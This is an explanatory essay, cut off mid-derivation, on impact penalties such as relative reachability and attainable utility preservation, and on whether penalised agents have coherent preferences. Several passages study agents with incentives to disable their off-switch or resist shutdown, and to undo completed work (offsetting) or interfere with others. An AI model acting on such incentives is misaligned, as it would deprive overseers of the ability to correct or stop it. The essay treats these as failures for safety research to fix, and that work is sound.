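# Impact and resource-use penalties and the coherence of an agent's preferences

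## What are impact penalties, and what counts as a coherent preference?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's objective so that the agent disturbs its surroundings no more than its task requires. The agent still earns a reward for the task, but the penalty grows with its effects on the world. Researchers measure those effects against a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The value of a result therefore depends on the baseline as well as the result itself. For example, an agent that breaks a vase receives a large penalty if the vase would otherwise be whole, but no penalty if it would have fallen and broken anyway.

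That raises a problem in decision theory, the study of what makes an agent's preferences coherent. In the standard theory, an agent ranks outcomes and chooses whatever does best on average. An agent whose score depends on things that never happened may not have such a ranking, or may not keep the same one over time. Without a stable ranking, an agent may abandon its own plans or accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it poorer.

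Designers use impact penalties because they can fairly easily write a reward for the task itself, but find it very hard to write one that covers everything else. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part, which would have to cover anything that could go wrong outside the task. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a coarse substitute for the missing environment part.

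Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea its general form:

$$U = u - \lambda \cdot \text{Impact}$$

Here u is the utility of the active goal, such as filtering spam, and λ is the penalty weight, which sets how much impact counts against the goal. A powerful enough spam filter could meet its goal by shutting down the internet, and the second term is meant to outweigh what it would gain by doing so. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded, with a score near the maximum not too difficult to reach, and they leave the impact term unbounded. If u can never exceed 10, and doing nothing scores zero on both terms, then no plan whose weighted impact exceeds 10 can beat doing nothing, however well it achieves the goal. If u were unbounded, a large enough gain in u would outweigh any amount of damage.

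A flat ban on damage is too rigid, though it is simpler than a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible change would forbid the agent from breaking the eggs, however high the reward. A penalty lets it break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but still deters it from walking through a vase to save a few seconds.

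### A robot, a room and a vase

The formal work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each step and a discount factor. For example, a robot starts in the top left square of a room with two rows of three squares and has to reach the top right. A vase stands on the top middle square and breaks if the robot enters that square. A state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The robot can move to a neighbouring square or take the no-op, written ∅, which has the same effect as switching it off for one step. Each action has only one possible result, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. Reaching the top right square gives a reward of 10 and ends the scoring.

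Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is 0.9 in this room. A policy specifies an action for every state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it. If the robot goes straight through the vase, it arrives on its second move, so the reward of 10 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it goes around by the bottom row, it arrives on its fourth move, so the reward is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

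The action value Q(s, a) is the total that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. At the start, Q is 9 for stepping onto the vase's square, 7.29 for stepping down, and 8.1 for waiting one step and then going straight through. So the robot breaks the vase, which is worth 1.71 more than stepping down because the reward does not depend on the vase.

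Krakovna and colleagues add the penalty to each step's reward:

$$R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

R is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, and d is the deviation measure, which expresses the difference between the actual state and the baseline as a number. Researchers use different letters for the weight (μ in Armstrong and Levinstein, β in Krakovna and colleagues), but here it is always λ.

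### Baseline, deviation measure and weight

Three baselines recur in the literature. The starting-state baseline is the state at the beginning of the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the episode began. The stepwise inaction baseline is what would follow if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Naiff and Goel (2023) review much the same three baselines in *Low-impact agency*, but call the last one future inaction. Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline that closely resembles initial inaction: a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on.

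Each choice of baseline assumes that something is already in good order. According to Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency* (2019), the assumption may be that the starting state is well arranged, that the processes running at the start are, or that those processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does. When the assumption is false, the agent has odd incentives, such as to interfere with changes that other people make or to undo its own finished work (offsetting). The baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for how well the agent does its job, a distinction that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws.

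The obvious deviation measure is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because it ignores magnitude. Once the way back is gone the measure stands at its maximum of 1, so after the first broken vase the next ninety-nine are free. Their alternative, relative reachability (RR), looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

$$\text{Reach}(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

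$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{Reach}(s'_t; s) - \text{Reach}(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor for reachability, so Reach is close to 1 for a nearby state and 0 for one the agent can never reach. The second line is the average, over all states in S, of how much less reachable each state is from the actual state than from the baseline state, with any increase in reachability counted as zero.

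The room has eleven states, five with the vase whole and six with it broken, because the robot cannot stand on the vase's square without breaking the vase. With γ_r = 1, Reach is 1 wherever a route exists. For this count, we assume the robot can keep walking after it arrives. It can then reach all eleven states while the vase is whole, but only six once it is broken, so the penalty for breaking it is 5/11, about 0.45, times λ. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty applies only on the step that breaks the vase, because on the next step the vase is broken whether the robot moves or not. With λ = 5, the straight route is worth 9 − 2.27 = 6.73, less than the 7.29 for going round, and any λ above about 3.76 is enough to save the vase. The λ needed depends on the baseline. Under initial inaction, the penalty applies again on the robot's second step, since the vase is still whole in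 the world where the robot never moved, and a λ of about 1.98 suffices.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the proposal of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, which need not include the right one and can even be random. Each has its own action values, and the penalty adds up how far an action shifts them from where the no-op would leave them:

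$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$$R_{AUP} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

R and the penalty are those of the current state and action, and the scaling term is the total auxiliary value open to the agent if it does nothing this step. It is there because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary: double them all and the penalty doubles too, but the ratio stays put. (This version of the term needs positive auxiliary rewards; a designer can also divide by the penalty of some mild action.)

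The robot has two auxiliary rewards. One gives it 1 for each step the vase is whole, and the other gives it 1 for each step it spends on the far square. After a no-op at the start, their values are 10 and 8.1, and the scale is their sum, 18.1. Stepping onto the vase drops the first value to 0 and raises the second to 9. The penalty is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9, and its ratio to the scale is 0.60. Stepping down leaves the first value unchanged and lowers the second to 7.29, for a ratio of 0.04. The discounted sum of these ratios is about 0.70 over the straight route and 0.17 over the detour, and a λ above roughly 3.2 makes the robot take the detour.

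The 0.9 in that sum is there because breaking the vase puts the robot nearer the far square, and AUP counts improvements as impact too. Relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues defend the absolute value with the case of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down if it does nothing. Avoiding the shutdown makes the agent better able to pursue nearly every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that. Krakovna and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the attainable-utility measure with one auxiliary reward for each state is a version of relative reachability, apart from whether gains count as well as losses.

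Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the penalty weight λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward may be misspecified. In their small grid-based test environments, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour, and λ had an upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal in these environments gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

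The formula is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the AUP reward unchanged. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a decision-maker's objective as the expected outcome of an action minus a weight times the action's harm rate relative to a reference action. One of its examples compares surgery with less invasive treatment.

### Five tests

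Writers who call these objectives incoherent do not all mean the same thing, and five separate tests are in play.

The oldest is a set of four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They concern lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, such as "late, vase whole" and "early, vase broken", the robot prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers late-and-whole to early-and-broken, and early-and-broken to never arriving, it also prefers late-and-whole to never arriving. Independence means that if it prefers late-and-whole to early-and-broken, it also prefers a coin flip between late-and-whole and a power cut to a coin flip between early-and-broken and the same power cut. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) likens this axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, since whatever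 the two lotteries share drops out. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes be as good as the middle one. With λ = 5 and relative reachability, the robot is indifferent between early-and-broken for certain (6.73) and a gamble with about a 92% chance of late-and-whole (7.29) and an 8% chance of never setting out (0).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Satisfying the axioms is therefore equivalent to "fitting expected utility".

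The second test is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to still prefer its plan for a later moment when that moment comes. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a formal version for two plans that begin with the same step. If the agent will like the first plan's continuation at least as well as the second's in every possible next state, it must like the first plan at least as well now. A robot fails this test if it plans to go round the vase but halfway there prefers to cut through, despite having learnt nothing new.

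The next condition is the absence of cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard argument against cycles, the money pump. An agent holds A but likes B at least as well, so it accepts a swap. It likes C at least as well as B, so it swaps again. But it strictly prefers A to C, so it pays a small sum to get A back. It ends up with A and less money, even though each trade fit its preferences. Transitivity already rules this out for a ranking that stays fixed. The absence of cycles is a separate condition because it covers conduct over time, and a baseline that moves with the agent might let it cycle through the same options even if its ranking at each moment were transitive.

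Menu dependence, the fourth, is present when the ranking of two options changes with which other options, or which default, are available. Impact penalties may be menu-dependent because the default is part of their formula. If the designers keep λ = 5, relative reachability and the stepwise baseline, but change the robot's default action from standing still to rolling right, the baseline on the first step contains a broken vase. Going straight through then incurs no penalty, and the robot prefers it by 9 to 7.29. The room and everything that physically happens on either route are the same as before.

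The last test is whether the agent has the same preferences from one episode to the next. If the robot broke the vase yesterday and nobody replaced it, then under a starting-state baseline, the fragments count as part of the room's normal condition today.

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so these people violate independence, but their preferences contain no cycle. An agent could also satisfy all four axioms within every episode but have its baseline reset overnight.

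### What counts as an outcome

All five tests apply to outcomes or options, but none specifies how finely to describe them. Suppose two runs end with the robot on the far square and the vase in pieces. In one run the robot broke the vase, and in the other a cat broke it and would have done so whatever the robot did. The final states are identical, but the penalised scores differ, so no ranking of final states can match the robot's behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) calls the condition that fails here path-obliviousness, the strictest of the three conditions it places on preferences over whole trajectories.

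The conflict disappears if a whole history counts as the outcome, because the robot steps onto the vase in one history and not in the other. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make this choice in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They state the four axioms over complete sequences of observations and actions, and point out that any utility u over histories then yields a step-by-step reward almost trivially, since the reward for a step can be the amount by which it raises u. That reward may depend on everything that came before, so they need a fifth axiom to get one that depends only on the latest step.

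Even whole histories may be too coarse to serve as outcomes. Suppose a pressure mat under the robot's first square is wired so that the vase would topple if the robot stood still for one step. The robot walks off at once, straight through the vase, and sees and does exactly what it would have without the mat. Its penalty under stepwise inaction is now 0 instead of 2.27, although the only change is in what would have happened if it had stood still. Identical histories cannot have different counterfactuals within a single MDP, because the transition probabilities are fixed and the history determines the counterfactual, at least as a probability distribution. They can differ between two rooms, or between two episodes if somebody lays the mat overnight. In those cases, the outcome has to include both the history and its counterfactual.

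Decision theorists have allowed for outcomes of this last kind. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson extended a standard theory to propositions about what would have happened, so that winning nothing can be worse for someone who turned down a sure prize. John Broome similarly answers apparent violations of transitivity by saying that if the context of a choice matters to the agent, the description of the option should include it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that any pattern of choice becomes consistent if outcomes are described finely enough, in which case the axioms would rule nothing out. One remedy is to restrict which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Whether the robot's preferences are incoherent then depends on whether it may reasonably care about a wire under the floor that it never triggered.

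## How does the choice of baseline make value depend on the path taken?

The baseline determines how much of the history affects the agent's score. Lindner and colleagues write the baseline state as a function b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t) of the starting state, the previous state and the time. The starting-state baseline depends only on s₀. Initial inaction also depends on t, because the world may keep changing while the agent does nothing. Stepwise inaction depends only on sₜ₋₁.

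Stepwise inaction therefore suits reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The usual algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), by Vika (Victoria Krakovna), points out that initial inaction lacks this property. A robot beside the vase is in the same state at step 3 as at step 30, but at step 30 it is compared with a do-nothing world that is 27 steps further along. A designer can restore the property by drawing one baseline state at random from the do-nothing history, or by computing a single penalty at the start that compares the agent's whole course with doing nothing. The single penalty requires a complete model of the environment, while the random draw requires only a forecast of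 what the no-op does.

Even with a Markov penalty, where each step's penalty depends only on that step, the total can depend on the route. The total is the sum of the step penalties, and different routes contain different steps.

### Four steps back to the same square

In the room with the vase, nothing moves unless the robot moves it. Take one auxiliary goal, reaching the far square, and let its attainable value V be 0.9 raised to the number of moves the robot still needs by the shortest way. V is 0.81 at the start and 0.729 on the square below. Because the no-op leaves everything where it is, the stepwise baseline is simply the previous state, and the penalty for a move depends on how V changes from one state to the next. If losses count as positive and gains as negative, the total over T steps is

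$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big] = V(s_0)-V(s_T)$$

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain. A path that returns to its starting state therefore has a total penalty of zero, and any two paths between the same two states have the same total. If the penalty counts only losses, or takes the absolute value of each change, a gain can no longer cancel an earlier loss. The table gives the undiscounted totals, before multiplying by λ, for three four-step paths.

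| Four steps | Starting state or initial inaction | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, absolute | Stepwise, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, wait, wait, up | 0.243 | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0 |
| Down, up, down, up | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.324 | 0 |

All three paths end at the same moment, with the robot on its first square and the vase whole. The starting-state and initial inaction baselines are the same here because the room is static, and both penalize the robot for time spent away from that square. A stepwise baseline penalizes it for moves. It therefore ranks the second and third rows in the opposite order from the other two baselines, although the final state is the same.

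Discounting makes even the signed version depend on the path. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 0.081 on one step and a gain of 0.081 on the next leave a net penalty of 0.0081. Setting each step's penalty to V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) fixes this, because the total then depends only on the two end states and the number of steps. AUP's scaling term also causes path dependence. It varies between states, so a loss and an equal gain may be divided by different numbers and fail to cancel.

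Relative reachability with γ_r = 1 is an exception in a static, deterministic world. Any state the robot can reach from its next state, it can already reach from its current one, so reachability never increases and the losses add up to the same total by every route. Krakovna and colleagues compute the measure for a world with two vases and four states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. By the same formula, breaking the other adds 1/4 under the stepwise baseline, and the total is 3/4 in either order.

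A designer could avoid route dependence in general by using signed changes, but the agent would then earn a bonus for every gain in ability, including the gain from avoiding a shutdown. It could also offset damage in one place with an improvement elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalising a fall in empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states. If an agent replaced a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and it would then receive no penalty for the lost object. Counting such losses separately makes the penalty depend to some extent on the route. A driver who pays a toll on one of two roads to the same town also values the two routes differently, so path dependence alone does not settle whether the expected-utility axioms hold.

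### Starting-state baseline: the sushi belt

The baselines differ much more once the world can change by itself. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action, and a customer eats the dish at the end of the belt. The agent has to reach a goal square. It knocks the dish off the belt if it steps into the dish's square, but it can reach the goal in the same number of steps without doing so.

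At the start, nobody has eaten the dish. Once the customer has finished, the starting-state baseline counts every state with an uneaten dish as a loss, so the agent interferes by taking away the customer's food to reduce its penalty. The same baseline can penalise the movement of a clock's hands, which is Turner and colleagues' example of a state's normal evolution.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave interference a formal definition. Set the task reward to zero everywhere. If some policy now earns more than the baseline policy does, there is an interference incentive. Their smallest example has two states, x₀ and x₁. Doing nothing lets the world pass from x₀ to x₁ for good, while another action holds it at x₀. Instead of a penalty, the agent receives a bonus for its ability to carry out an unknown future task, which consists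 of reaching x₀ with probability F(0) or x₁ with probability F(1). The agent does better by holding the world still whenever

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

At γ = 0.9, it interferes unless x₁ is at least ten times as likely as x₀ to be the next goal.

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to run an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the episode began, and to give the real agent no extra credit for future tasks that the reference agent could not achieve. They prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy can then earn more than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero. In a random environment, the comparison must be with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over all the possibilities. Suppose a person knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions, and should not break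 the vase itself on the others. They suggest fixing the environment's random seed, but do not know how to do so outside a simulator.

### Initial inaction: rescuing a vase and putting it back

The initial inaction baseline removes the incentive to take the sushi, because the customer would also eat it if the agent did nothing. But it creates a different problem when the task is to prevent something. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the belt, where it will fall off the end and break, and reward the agent for taking it off.

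Suppose the rescue earns a reward of 50, the episode lasts 20 steps and there is no discounting. If the robot did nothing, the vase would break at step 5. The robot takes it off the belt at step 3. From step 5 onwards, it receives a penalty of 2 for each step on which the vase is whole, because the vase is broken in the baseline. If the robot keeps the vase safe, it is penalised for 16 steps and ends with 50 − 32 = 18. If it returns the vase to the belt at step 5 and the vase breaks at step 7, it is penalised for 2 steps and ends with 50 − 4 = 46. The robot therefore scores 28 more by putting the vase back to be broken than by keeping it safe.

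This behavior is called offsetting. A smaller λ narrows the difference but does not remove it, as long as the robot loses nothing by putting the vase back. How much the robot values a whole vase on the floor depends on a history in which the vase broke.

In a long episode, the actual world and the do-nothing world may diverge for reasons that have little to do with damage. Lindner and colleagues point out that in chaotic environments even ordinary movement makes a large difference to the later state. The agent then either stays still or, if the designer lowers λ enough for it to move, has little reason to avoid real side effects. Stepwise inaction has the same problem, since a single action can also set off a large chaotic change. Lindner and colleagues propose, following a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein, comparing the probabilities of states instead of two particular histories, so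 that disturbances the agent did not cause average out.

### Stepwise inaction: effects already under way

The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot once, when it takes the vase off the belt. If that penalty is 2 and returning the vase adds another 2, leaving the vase off the belt has a value of 48 and returning it has a value of 46, so the robot has no reason to put it back.

A comparison of the states one step later, however, misses anything slow. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole on the next step and the penalty is zero. When the vase breaks, it breaks in the baseline as well. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. They run one forecast from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and take a discounted average of V along each:

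$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

The state in brackets is the forecast state after k steps. Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards, let γ be 0.9, and let the vase break two steps after it goes on the belt. The forecast from the baseline has value 1, and the forecast from the actual state has value 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The difference of 0.81 is the penalty for the step that put the vase on the belt. If the vase took twenty steps to break, the penalty would be only 0.12.

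Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after that step. They also give an example in which a comparison without forecasts fails badly. A system will shut down unless the agent disables the off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ). Waiting one step and disabling it then is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the baseline were an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 that they used in their experiments.

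The forecasts also have a weakness, because they assume the agent stops acting after its current move. According to Lindner and colleagues, when an agent considers a jump, the forecast cannot include the agent's landing. They suggest basing the forecast on the agent's current policy instead.

A harder case is the door example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020). The agent must open the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Suppose that reaching the shop earns a reward of 10, losing the vase carries a penalty of 5 and there is no discounting. Opening the door immediately incurs the penalty of 5, because the vase is then forecast to break. One step later, the baseline includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent ends with 5. If only losses count, closing the door also leaves the agent with 5, so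 the slightest effort of closing it is enough to make the agent leave it open. If gains count too, closing the door adds another penalty of 5, because the vase would have broken had the agent stood still. The agent then ends with 0, having been penalized both for damage that never happens and for preventing it.

Under initial inaction, with the damage counted once on arrival at the shop, the agent would end with 10 if it closed the door and 5 if it left the door open.

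Vika gives a driving example of the same problem. A car must accelerate to reach its destination, and once it is moving, doing nothing takes it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is the default, so running the light incurs no penalty and braking probably does. One commenter asked whether an impact measure should also judge the baseline, since some defaults are terrible. Vika answered that the baseline only filters out effects the agent did not cause, and that specifying what ought to happen usually requires human input for each environment. But here the agent did set the car in motion, and a stepwise baseline cannot distinguish the effects of its earlier actions from those of the weather, because both are already in the previous state.

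### The gridworld experiments of 2018 and 2019

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every pair of state and action and updates it from experience. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 stood for the behaviour the designers wanted, and 0 for the unsafe behaviour.

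Besides the sushi and vase belts, the experiments included a room with a box in the agent's way. The agent can take the quickest route by pushing the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one by pushing it aside. The table covers relative reachability (RR), the attainable-utility measure (AU) and unreachability, which measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state.

| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
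|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | 0.8 | RR and AU score 0; unreachability does not interfere | All near 1 | All near 1 |
| Vase belt | 0.98 | All do well | Discounted RR and unreachability score 0; results for other versions vary | All do well |
| Box | 0 | RR and AU near 1; unreachability 0 | RR and AU near 1; unreachability 0 | RR and AU near 1; unreachability 0 |

On the sushi belt, two of the penalties made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. The unreachability penalty avoided this only because the customer's meal made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and could not influence the agent's choice. It failed in the box room for a similar reason. Both ways of moving the box are irreversible, so both incurred the full penalty and the agent took the shorter one.

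Under the initial inaction baseline, results on the vase belt depend on the deviation measure. If the measure uses undiscounted reachability and counts only losses, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty, because the agent can always put it back, so there is nothing to offset. Every version that used absolute differences offset the rescue. Discounted attainable utility with only losses counted sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to convergence problems.

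These scores show each design under favourable conditions. For each combination of penalty and environment, Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300, using a performance measure that the agent never saw. A designer who could measure unwanted side effects that well would have less need for an impact penalty. The agents also had a perfect model of what the no-op would do.

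Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each built around one side effect. In Options the agent can push a crate into a corner, and in Damage it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction it can disable its off-switch. Offset reuses the example of the vase on the belt, and in Interference the agent can stop a pallet on its way to a person. They ran AUP with 30 random auxiliary rewards, a λ of 0.67 and forecasts up to the ninth step. They varied AUP's design choices one at a time, and compared it with RR and a Q-learner with no penalty.

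| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| RR | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without forecasts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, initial inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
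| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

RR and initial-inaction AUP both failed Offset because they compared the current state with a world in which the vase had already fallen off the belt. After the rescue, the auxiliary values (for RR, the reachability of states) differed from those in that world on every remaining step, so both agents collected the reward and put the vase back. The AUP result is better evidence about baselines because only the baseline changed, whereas RR also counted only losses, used different auxiliary rewards and had a λ of 0.2. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that RR passes with undiscounted reachability, as it did on Krakovna and colleagues' vase belt. They expected RR to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and absolute differences, but did not run that version.

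### What later work has done with the baselines

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues changed their recommendation because of the door example and now preferred to run the baseline from the beginning of the episode. In the sushi restaurant, their future-task agent interfered in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. When a neural network estimated the future-task values, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. The other environments tested for side effects such as breaking vases and trapping boxes, but not for offsetting, the known fault of initial inaction. The case for returning to initial inaction is therefore based on argument.

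Other work, such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), kept the stepwise version. That paper puts an agent in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent gets a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for any loss in auxiliary value relative to doing nothing on that step. Another term rewards actions that improve the trapped person's prospects and penalizes actions that worsen them.

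With the damage penalty but not the second term, the agent rescued nobody when the person was away from its path. With both, it rescued the person 99.8% of the time, and when nobody was in the vat, it left the vat intact 99.2% of the time. In the hardest layout, it took a longer route to smash one vat instead of two. Tong and colleagues justify the stepwise baseline by arguing that it does not penalise one action many times. But their vats and trapped person do not move, so there is never an ongoing effect for the agent to stop, and the door problem cannot arise.

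Two works from 2026 also compare actions one step at a time. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows the reference action to come from a baseline policy instead of being a no-op. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* defines side effects for software agents that send emails, make payments and write to databases. An action counts as a side effect if it changes the probabilities for certain external systems compared with a no-op, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. The reversibility condition exempts many cases in which AUP would penalise both a change and its reversal.

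### Penalise delayed effects, or prevent offsetting?

Vika concludes that the stepwise baseline cannot both penalise delayed effects properly and avoid bad incentives to offset. It removes every reason to offset, including good ones, such as the reasons to close the front door after opening it or to brake after accelerating. Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether that effect was part of the task. Saving the vase is the purpose of the rescue, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. None of the three baselines accounts for this difference.

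She proposes returning to the initial inaction baseline, allowing all offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the effects that matter. Designers can specify the task fairly easily, so she would give the reward for the vase task in every state where the vase is safe, instead of at the moment of rescue.

Suppose the robot in the earlier example earns 3 for each step the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward of 50. Leaving the vase off for eighteen steps is worth 54 − 32 = 22, and returning it after two steps is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so the vase survives. At 1 per step, leaving it off is worth −14 and returning it is worth −2, so the robot does best to ignore the vase. The repair works only if the designer sets the reward high enough relative to λ.

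When such a reward is impractical and the agent rarely earns rewards, she suggests restarting the do-nothing history from the current state each time it earns one. The vase is then safe in the baseline too, so the agent incurs a penalty for putting it back on the belt. This version still needs forecasts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch delayed effects.

Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting unsolved. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore the harm that the finished task causes. Many tasks have no finished state and instead give small rewards along the way. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the work is done also has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph of the environment to protect the effects of reaching the goal, while letting the agent undo other effects. They outline this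 only for tasks with a distinct goal state, and somebody has to supply the graph.

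## Does a penalised objective still obey the axioms of expected utility?

A penalised objective obeys the axioms of expected utility if an outcome is a whole history inside one fixed environment, but not if an outcome is only the state of the world the agent leaves behind.

Turner and colleagues' formula for AUP gives each state-action pair in an MDP a constant penalty, because the MDP's transition probabilities never change. Replacing the task reward with R_AUP therefore gives an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and transitions.

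An agent that maximises the expected discounted sum of R_AUP assigns a number to every history and ranks lotteries over histories by the average of those numbers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds in both directions, so any such ranking satisfies all four axioms. The proof still applies when each number depends partly on the do-nothing counterfactual.

The proof assumes that the agent knows its auxiliary values. Turner and colleagues' learning agent estimates them while learning what to do, so the reward it pursues changes with its estimates. They prove that under Q-learning the AUP reward and its action values converge with probability 1. Until they converge, the agent may rank the same two histories differently in different episodes, although the environment has not changed.

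### From the four axioms to a reward for each step

The four axioms guarantee a utility only for each complete history. An agent whose preferences satisfy only these axioms might have to consult its entire past before every move. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* adds further conditions, each stronger than the last, and derives the resulting form of the utility.

Memorylessness requires that the agent's preference between two continuations from a state not depend on how it reached that state. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier on the value of everything after it. Additivity extends this requirement to comparisons in which the continuations are parts of larger lotteries, which forces every multiplier to be 1 and makes utility a plain sum of rewards. Under path-obliviousness, a trajectory's utility is the difference between a number attached to its last state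 and one attached to its first. The undiscounted signed penalty has this form because its total is V(s₀) − V(s_T), but AUP and relative reachability generally do not.

Bowling and colleagues use a single extra axiom, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

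Here t is one step, A and B are lotteries over histories, t·A is A with that step placed in front, and ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big]$$

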